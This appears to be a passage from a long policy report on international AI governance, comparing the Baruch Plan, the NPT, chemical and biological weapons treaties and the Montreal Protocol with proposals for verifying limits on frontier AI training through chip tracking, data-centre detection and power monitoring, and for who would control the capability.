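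Inspection raised a similar problem, because inspectors who saw enough to reassure Washington would also have learned where American bombers could strike. Several American generals favoured a preventive war. In Gan's model, monitoring reduces the value of an agreement to both countries. Stalin might have lost his whole weapons programme by admitting monitors.

In December 1946, ten countries voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Between 1947 and 1959, the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 to more than 10,000.

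Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away.

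Zaidi and Dafoe think two equally strong powers might have found it easier to design a fair exchange. This is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, since neither has a monopoly on frontier AI. But in Gan's model, close competitors have less time to respond to a breakout, so equality could also make an agreement harder to keep.

The plan would also have deliberately concentrated the technology, because only the authority could have researched atomic explosives. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation predicted that any such body would in reality be American. The two countries were therefore arguing partly about who would control a monopoly.

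### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. His proposal led to the IAEA's creation in 1957. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the IAEA as a weaker version of Baruch's authority, because it oversees nuclear material instead of owning it. By then geologists had found that uranium was too common for one body to control every mine.

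The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made inspection part of a wider bargain. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check that nobody diverts their nuclear material to weapons. In return, they have a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Every member also promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and it sets no deadline for disarmament.

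More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has succeeded in building one while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Iraq tried while it was a member, working at sites it had not declared, and inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but members don't have to accept it.

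The numbers may overstate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because countries that didn't want nuclear weapons had the least reason not to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies with differing results and considers whether such research can isolate the treaty's effect at all. Bell et al. (2023) cite research attributing the end of weapons programmes in West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, among others, to American pressure.

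Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that both the bargain and the pressure were necessary. The superpowers had to work together to coerce some countries, and they could manage this only because most others accepted the bargain voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this arrangement substantially reduced proliferation. Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. In a discussion published by ISSF, an online forum on international security, Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany and to each superpower's ability by then to destroy the other.

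This makes the NPT the best evidence on both claims. Two hostile states managed a decisive technology together for decades while fighting proxy wars, so the claim that rivals can't cooperate can't be true of all rivals. But they cooperated to keep the technology from other countries while holding on to it themselves, as the concentration claim predicts.

### India's objection and the states outside

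India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it stopped new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but let the five existing holders build as many as they liked. The treaty's cutoff date for nuclear tests also rewarded states for testing early. China, which tested in 1964, became a recognised nuclear power, while India, which tested in 1974, could have joined only by giving up its weapons option. Argentina and Brazil also called the treaty discriminatory and did not join until the 1990s.

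Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both now have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. That gives other countries little time to respond if the departing state has already prepared a weapons programme.

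The five recognised powers have not disarmed. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the nine armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. That is far below the Cold War peak, but New START, which limited the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Countries without nuclear weapons had already lost some leverage in 1995, when the members extended the NPT indefinitely instead of for a fixed period.

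In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a final statement. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful nuclear technology. But the treaty remains in force, with 191 member states according to *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (Việt Nam News, 2026).

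### Clubs of nuclear suppliers

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for selling nuclear equipment and material. Another group, the Zangger Committee, had already begun listing goods that a country should export only if the buyer accepted inspection. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has generally required buyers that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states to open all their nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, including those unrelated to the sale.

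*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers act as a cartel. It also argues that competition between great powers makes such a cartel harder to maintain. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules, although India had nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

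American limits on AI chips resemble a supplier club, since they depend on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Judging by the nuclear clubs, such limits can delay a determined buyer but need agreement among all the important sellers. Supplier clubs also cause resentment, because a country that joined the NPT on the promise of peaceful nuclear technology may see export conditions imposed by a group it can't join as a breach of that promise.

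### Biological and chemical weapons

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, all members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and no member is exempt. But the convention created no body to inspect members. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the weapons programme until 1992. Some former participants said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the Soviet Union may have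 broken the agreement because it feared the other side would, as a player might in a stag hunt. The United States had abandoned its own biological weapons in 1969 but could not prove it.

Inspectors might not have solved the problem, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a tiny sample, using equipment that vaccine makers also use, and quickly destroy the evidence. The United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would put companies' trade secrets and its own biodefence work at risk.

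The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a much stronger system for checking compliance. Members must declare their weapons and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors also visit private chemical plants that make or use certain substances. A member can demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Chemical companies helped negotiators design inspections that would protect their trade secrets. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, which gave American producers a reason to urge the Senate to ratify it.

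By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, 16 years after the original deadline. The convention did not end all use of chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its government had carried out further attacks. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

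That veto makes Baruch's demand look more reasonable. Wallace had called the veto question meaningless because other countries could always respond to a violation on their own, even by going to war. The United States and its allies did launch air strikes on Syria, but the chemical attacks did not stop permanently. Even when inspectors establish that a country cheated, its rivals may still be unwilling to do what an effective punishment requires.

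### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

The Montreal Protocol restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, along with other substances that damage the ozone layer. A country that keeps using them gets all the savings but suffers only part of the damage, so the negotiators made it more expensive to stay out of the treaty and cheaper to join.

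The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading restricted ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so a country outside the agreement lost more of its market as others joined. Poorer countries had ten extra years to meet the first limits. In 1990 the members created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer countries' additional cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

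Suppose that if a poor country joined the agreement, it would gain 1 from a healthier ozone layer but spend 3 on new equipment. It would lose 2, so it would stay out. If a fund paid 2.5 of the equipment cost, the country would gain 0.5 by joining. A trade ban that cost non-members 3 would also make joining the better choice, but the country would still be 2 worse off than before the agreement. A fund is therefore likely to cause less resentment than trade measures alone.

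Substitutes for CFCs made the agreement much easier. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed limits but accepted them in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It was well placed to sell the replacements, which cost more. That made it one of Yandle's bootleggers, and its smaller competitors had good reason to complain, but the rule it supported still protected the public. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

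Compliance was not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, which they had detected without entering any factories. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

Other refrigerants could keep food cold without CFCs, but a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute. A country that gives one up loses the advantage it wanted. Sharing the benefits of AI could reduce that loss for countries far behind the frontier, though it would do less for a rival that wanted military superiority.

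### Conditions that recur

Past agreements can be chosen to support pessimism about AI cooperation, by citing the Baruch Plan and Biopreparat, or optimism, by citing the agreement to protect the ozone layer. Nuclear comparisons are especially common, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Even a longer list of treaties would be misleading, because governments are more likely to sign treaties on problems that are easier to solve.

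With that caution, the strongest pattern is that powerful states rarely gave up something they considered decisive. Under the NPT they kept their nuclear weapons. They renounced chemical and biological weapons after most military planners had come to value them less than nuclear ones, and they gave up CFCs once they could replace them. In 1946 the United States would not surrender its atomic monopoly on trust, and the Soviet Union would not accept permanent inferiority. If this pattern holds for AI, an agreement that let the current leaders keep their models would be easier to reach than one that made them give them up, but it would also be the kind of agreement that critics of concentration fear.

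Agreements also worked better when cheating left physical traces. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and chemical weapons, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air, but a small culture of bacteria is much easier to hide. Benefits for members and penalties for countries that stayed out mattered too. None of these conditions guaranteed success, since North Korea left the NPT despite inspections, sanctions and offers of aid.

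### How AI differs

Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. But agreements between governments can also bind companies, as later treaties have done. OPCW inspectors visit private factories because governments have agreed to admit them, and the Montreal Protocol regulates chemical companies through national law. An AI agreement could bind AI companies in similar ways if the leading states wanted it to.

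Commercial value is a harder problem. In the 1940s nobody was sure what nuclear energy would be worth, but businesses around the world already use AI. A limit on frontier models would have an immediate cost, much of it to countries and companies that posed no military threat. The military value of AI may also keep growing. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful.

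AI also changes faster than most treaties can. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure stays useful for decades because it depends on physics. A compute threshold can become outdated within a few years as training becomes more efficient. Amending the NPT requires a majority of its members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every member on the IAEA's board, and the change then binds only countries that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol is more flexible. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification, and a two-thirds vote is enough if they can't reach consensus. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, but a state that expected to lose such votes might refuse to join.

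AI models can be copied, which creates a problem that earlier inspectors did not face in the same form. The IAEA can notice when plutonium is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place and the developer's records still balance. Germs also multiply, but growing them takes a living sample and a laboratory, whereas a thief can send a file across a border in minutes. Inspectors would therefore learn little from an inventory of models about who had them, but they could more easily count the chips that train and run them.

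## Whether limits on AI development could be verified

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can look for the buildings, electricity and cooling those chips need. Dasdan's case that racing is inevitable relies partly on the common claim that nobody could check an AI agreement because AI is software. That claim holds for finished models, which are easy to copy, but not for training.

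The chips also come from very few suppliers. Only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, divides verification into four questions. Did developers train and run their models as they declared? Do those models follow the rules? Does the declared work account for all the computing at known sites? Are there large undeclared sites?

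A violator has to beat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at three of the checks and 20% at the fourth, the chance of detection is about 20%. Adding a second, independent method that also catches 20% of violations at the weakest check would raise that chance to 36%. This is slightly above the 32% that deterred a breakout in Gan's example, provided the warning came in time.

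### Counting chips from the factory

Under most proposals, inspectors would track AI chips from the factory through packaging and sale to a declared data centre, and eventually to their destruction. They could check random samples instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips were missing from their recorded locations, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

No such system exists yet, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, open research by the group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

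A chip's sales record does not show where the chip is now. Smugglers have taken export-controlled chips into China, and Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that by mid-November 2026 President Trump had authorised action against suspected illegal transfers three times that year. Inspectors could track new chips more easily than chips already sold. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production, because so few factories can make the chips.

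A chip registry would reveal how much computing power a country had and where it was. A rival could use the locations to choose military targets, although Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Locating the data centres

Most large data centres are not secret. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible facilities, and used building permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. A government can use these methods without a rival's cooperation, and they expose little that the rival was keeping secret.

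Closer checks would need consent. Electricity companies could share their records, and inspectors could visit a data centre during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Because such visits might expose unrelated government work nearby, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible.

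### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out whether it is training a new model or serving customers with an old one, and its electricity use offers a clue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but says that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. It also found no published study of how often such a test would raise a false alarm. Even a fairly accurate test could cause many disputes. If inspectors checked 1,000 honest sites every month with a test that wrongly flagged 5% of them, they would get about 50 false alarms a month.

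Researchers are working on better tests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models an inspector who has only a facility's electricity meter. Training repeats the same steps, so in the model its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that is absent when the chips are serving customers. Equipment between the chips and the meter can weaken this signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses the current supplied to the chips. It cites recordings in which training is hidden within work declared as serving customers, which is closer to what an inspector would face.

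A stronger check would require the developer to submit its training records in a protected form: the code, the training data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would repeat random segments of the training run on chips they trusted and check that the results nearly matched. Sensors would also estimate the data centre's total computation, to show whether the declared runs accounted for all of it. Researchers still have to develop reliable defences against faked records, and the sensor estimates would be imprecise enough that a small violation could go unnoticed.

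Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four of their questions.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips keep signed records of their work | Early versions exist, but need much stronger security |
| Network taps | Sample the data that chips exchange | Needs development |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated training segments | Compare physical activity with declared work | Needs development |
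| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Could start with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the other side's help | In use |

Security features in the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips were doing, but the inspected country might control the chips, and the inspectors might not trust the manufacturer. Security researchers have repeatedly broken such features. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

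Informants could expose a secret AI project without any new verification technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project on that scale would depend on many people keeping quiet. A government could reduce the risk of a leak by using a small, closely watched team, especially if AI systems did much of the work.

Inspectors may also need to know what a model can do, and they cannot reliably infer this from its training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could halt advanced AI development, treats assessing capabilities as a separate task in its *Summary* (2026).

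This stage would expose the most valuable secrets, including model weights, training methods and customers' data. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting them with a jointly guarded computer centre. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, while the developer would control what left the building, perhaps allowing out only a "pass" or "fail". A government might still refuse. Trump said "I'm not looking to open it up" when speaking about AI and China in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

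### Finding sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that inspectors could find most undisclosed facilities with at least the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming the owners make no deliberate effort to conceal them.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power use | Signs outside the building | Prospect of detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of that size | Good |
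| 1,000 | 1 MW | Equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Very low |

The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish the size below which detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure is not a lower limit on what can be detected, because more effort might reveal smaller sites and intelligence agencies may have secret methods. They also cannot rule out larger concealed facilities, of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

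Whether a small hidden site matters depends on what it could train. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a site with 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, in about nine and a half months, while a site with 1,000 chips would take almost eight years. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a project starting two years later could train an equally capable model on 1,000 chips in about ten and a half months.

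Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks. If a violation requires fewer chips, inspectors can still track each chip from the factory, but the smaller building that houses them is harder to find. Lowering the threshold would also greatly increase the number of sites to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

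Baker and colleagues conclude that an agreement probably could not keep a particular capability out of reach forever. An agreement could still give governments time to prepare defences, as a delayed release could.

Searching for hidden sites could also expose secrets unrelated to AI. Satellites can photograph a country without its consent, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and an inspector following up a suspicion might ask to enter a military base.

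### Why research is harder to check than hardware

Regulators can limit training by capping the number of computing operations, but to ban research that makes AI more capable, they would have to define which ideas the ban covers. Inspectors would often have to judge a project before anyone knew where it would lead.

Research also needs much less hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 GPUs provide. Scher, who works at MIRI, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

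But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones are useful. Inspectors could review the code for training runs at monitored data centres and look for methods that were unknown before the agreement. This would make a secret group's discovery harder to use at the largest sites, though it would not stop the group from making it.

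Scher lists 28 possible verification mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising for finding secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for authorities to focus on. Financial rewards might persuade some of them to report violations. The US financial markets regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also guesses that banning the research would cut it to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

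Automating AI research could make these methods much less effective. If AI systems did most of the research, a secret project would need chips but few people who might report it. Inspectors would then have to screen the questions and answers passing through AI services for signs of forbidden research, and cover nearly every relevant chip.

### What could work now and what needs development

Harack and colleagues judged whether states could verify different kinds of agreement immediately or after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as developers being able to spread training across many small data centres.

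| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

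The conclusion that limits could be verified at data centres is a forecast, which depends on installing new monitoring devices and building a computer centre that both sides can trust. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. One researcher, Miles Brundage, contributed to both reports, so their conclusions are not entirely independent. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one type of monitoring hardware, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work.

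Until that technology exists, an agreement to limit large training runs would have to rely mainly on declarations, satellites, intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. These might expose a huge secret project but could not prove that every declared data centre was following the rules. No known method can find every small cluster or establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

Limits on AI in weapons are hard to verify for political as well as technical reasons, because detailed checks would require access to military systems. The US Treasury secretary said that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Each country would find it very hard to check whether the other kept to this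 agreement.

### Who would control the inspections

Verification is easier when few companies and countries control the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could use export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in cooperating states. Koopmanschap and Barten propose gathering the chips in monitored facilities and halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track. The agreement could then hinder a country trying to build an independent chip industry. These measures might make cheating harder, but they would also entrench the existing suppliers and the governments that regulate them.

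Some proposed chips would block work that broke the rules. Whoever controlled the approvals could shut down a rival's data centres, so this method would turn an inspector into something close to a licensing authority. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Another design would report each approval to inspectors without letting them stop it.

Rival states could inspect each other or appoint a third party to do it. An international body might seem less likely to steal secrets, but it would lack the intelligence services of a major power. Smaller countries might therefore have to trust the United States and China to watch each other. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes a role for Australia, which has no frontier developers to favour and could test power monitoring in its own data centres. It concedes that Australia is unlikely to be seen as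 neutral because of its alliance with the United States.

The United States and China would also both have to build up their own expertise. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main US government agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, and that China has no equivalent specialised body.

Monitoring research would intrude much further into people's lives than counting chips. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure workplaces where they could not use their own phones or computers, and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects using thousands of chips, which excludes personal computers and most small laboratories. That protection would weaken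 if governments lowered the threshold because training had become more efficient.

Chip tracking could also reduce exclusion, because governments might replace bans on whole countries with limits on particular uses if buyers could prove how they used their chips. American policy in late 2026 was moving toward more exclusion. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners agreed in November to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. If such a group ran the chip registry, its members would learn where China's chips were without having to reveal their own. China would have little reason to cooperate unless its inspectors could check American data centres too.

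## Who would hold the capability under proposed agreements

Even if the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement, it would still have to settle who may build frontier AI. Researchers' proposals range from letting nobody build it to having one laboratory shared by many countries. Almost all of them would leave control with a small group of governments, though some offer everyone else a vote, a share of the benefits or a way to join the group.

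### A halt led by the United States and China

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think could take decades.

Training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, would be illegal. DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the proposed limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Anyone could train smaller models without permission. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

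Under the halt, companies could keep running their existing models and make limited changes to them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. A newcomer could adapt an open-weight model but could not train its own on that scale without a special exemption. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, so the newcomer could not easily catch up by using less compute. The halt would therefore largely preserve the companies' current ranking.

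An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, but it could admit others. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that applied the limits. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them, and no wider vote would be needed for them to take effect.

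Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites would also need the Council's consensus. Under this wording, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Baruch wanted to deny violators this kind of protection in 1946. Each country could still use its own intelligence agencies to watch the other.

Countries that joined the agreement could keep buying and using AI chips under monitoring. Those that stayed out would normally be unable to buy chips or chipmaking equipment, and might face sanctions. A violator could lose its hardware. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a project was aimed at superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it, even in a country that had never joined, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

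A country could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, so it might leave with less than it had when it joined. That discourages breakout but also gives a cautious government a reason not to join.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting companies keep building frontier models under national licences. A new International AI Organization would certify that each country's rules and its ability to enforce them met a common standard.

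Trager and colleagues model their proposal for certifying countries on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Under the proposal, members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Customs officers would struggle to tell whether a supplier had used an uncertified model to design a product. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

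In a stronger version, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law before being certified. Punishing a violator usually requires political will, but here the bans would apply automatically unless governments acted together to stop them. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, adds that the scheme would not require a treaty.

The stronger version could also fail, because Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets leave, other countries could follow in a cascade. Suppose that meeting the standard costs a country 5, and that exclusion from the American, European and Chinese markets would cost it 4, 3 and 3. While all three belong, staying out would cost the country 10, so it complies. If the United States leaves, exclusion costs 6 and the country still complies. If China leaves too, exclusion costs only 3 and the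 country drops out, which weakens the pressure on everyone else.

Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example of a standard, requiring licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Licensing would then become a condition of trade, and the usual objection that it protects incumbents would apply in every member country. Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, call industry capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern.

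The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower and hope that civilian rules will serve as a testing ground for it. Until arms control is agreed, a government could regulate its companies strictly while its own agencies built AI without restriction.

### A shared developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that only one organisation, supported by its member states, should be allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits fairly, while companies could still build narrow models for particular tasks. The proposal sets aside whether governments would agree to this and how they would enforce the ban.

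Like Baruch's atomic authority, the consortium would be a monopoly by design. It would remove the commercial race, but a single theft or takeover of its management could give the wrong people control of the most capable AI. Members would share control only to the extent that they could direct the models, since a country might have a vote on the budget but no say in what the models did.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together. This joint effort would begin with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining projects. National regulators would require risk assessments and might eventually have to approve each frontier training run. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor these national regulatory systems and promote access to AI. A Secure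 Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

Belfield bases the case for the partnership on cost. By 2030 a training run might use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 2,000 times the threshold in the American state laws, and require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Only the richest companies and states could afford that, so the realistic alternatives would be a project run by a technology giant or one government. Belfield thinks an allied project could be safer and more legitimate than either.

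If costs do rise that far, regulation would add little to the concentration, and a partnership would at least give more governments a say. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if frontier models became cheaper through better algorithms or training spread across many sites. China would also have little reason to see a monopoly shared among American allies as international control.

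Cullen O'Keefe, who also contributed to the 2023 white paper on licensing, proposes in *Chips for Peace* (2024) an agreement that would leave development with companies. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. Their control of the chip supply would give other countries a reason to accept the safety commitments.

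### Several institutions instead of one

Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that no single body could handle all the work of governing AI. It proposes a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no central authority, like those that deal with climate change. Separate groups would assess the science, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security. Each could have different members, so rivals might cooperate on science while allies went further on security. Work could begin through voluntary commitments, without waiting for a treaty.

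The drawbacks of a regime complex are gaps, duplication and forum shopping, in which a government that dislikes one institution turns to another or creates its own. The paper's example is cyberspace, where disagreement among the major powers left governance badly fragmented. A regime complex has no central body that could seize control of AI or stop a dangerous project.

| Proposal | Who may build frontier AI | Who decides | Pressure to join | What members receive | Punishment |
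|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Nobody, though existing models stay in use | The United States and China | No chips for outsiders; sanctions | Monitored chips | Loss of hardware, sanctions, sabotage or military strikes |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Licensed companies in certified countries | A mixed board of states, experts and civil society | Trade bans | Market access and help with monitoring | Loss of certification and trade |
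| Multinational developer (Hausenloy and colleagues) | One organisation | Its member states | Members alone share the benefits | A share of the benefits | Left open |
| Four institutions (Belfield) | Regulated companies, then an allied project | National regulators, an international agency and the partners | No advanced chips for uncertified countries | Chips and wider access to AI | Loss of chip imports |
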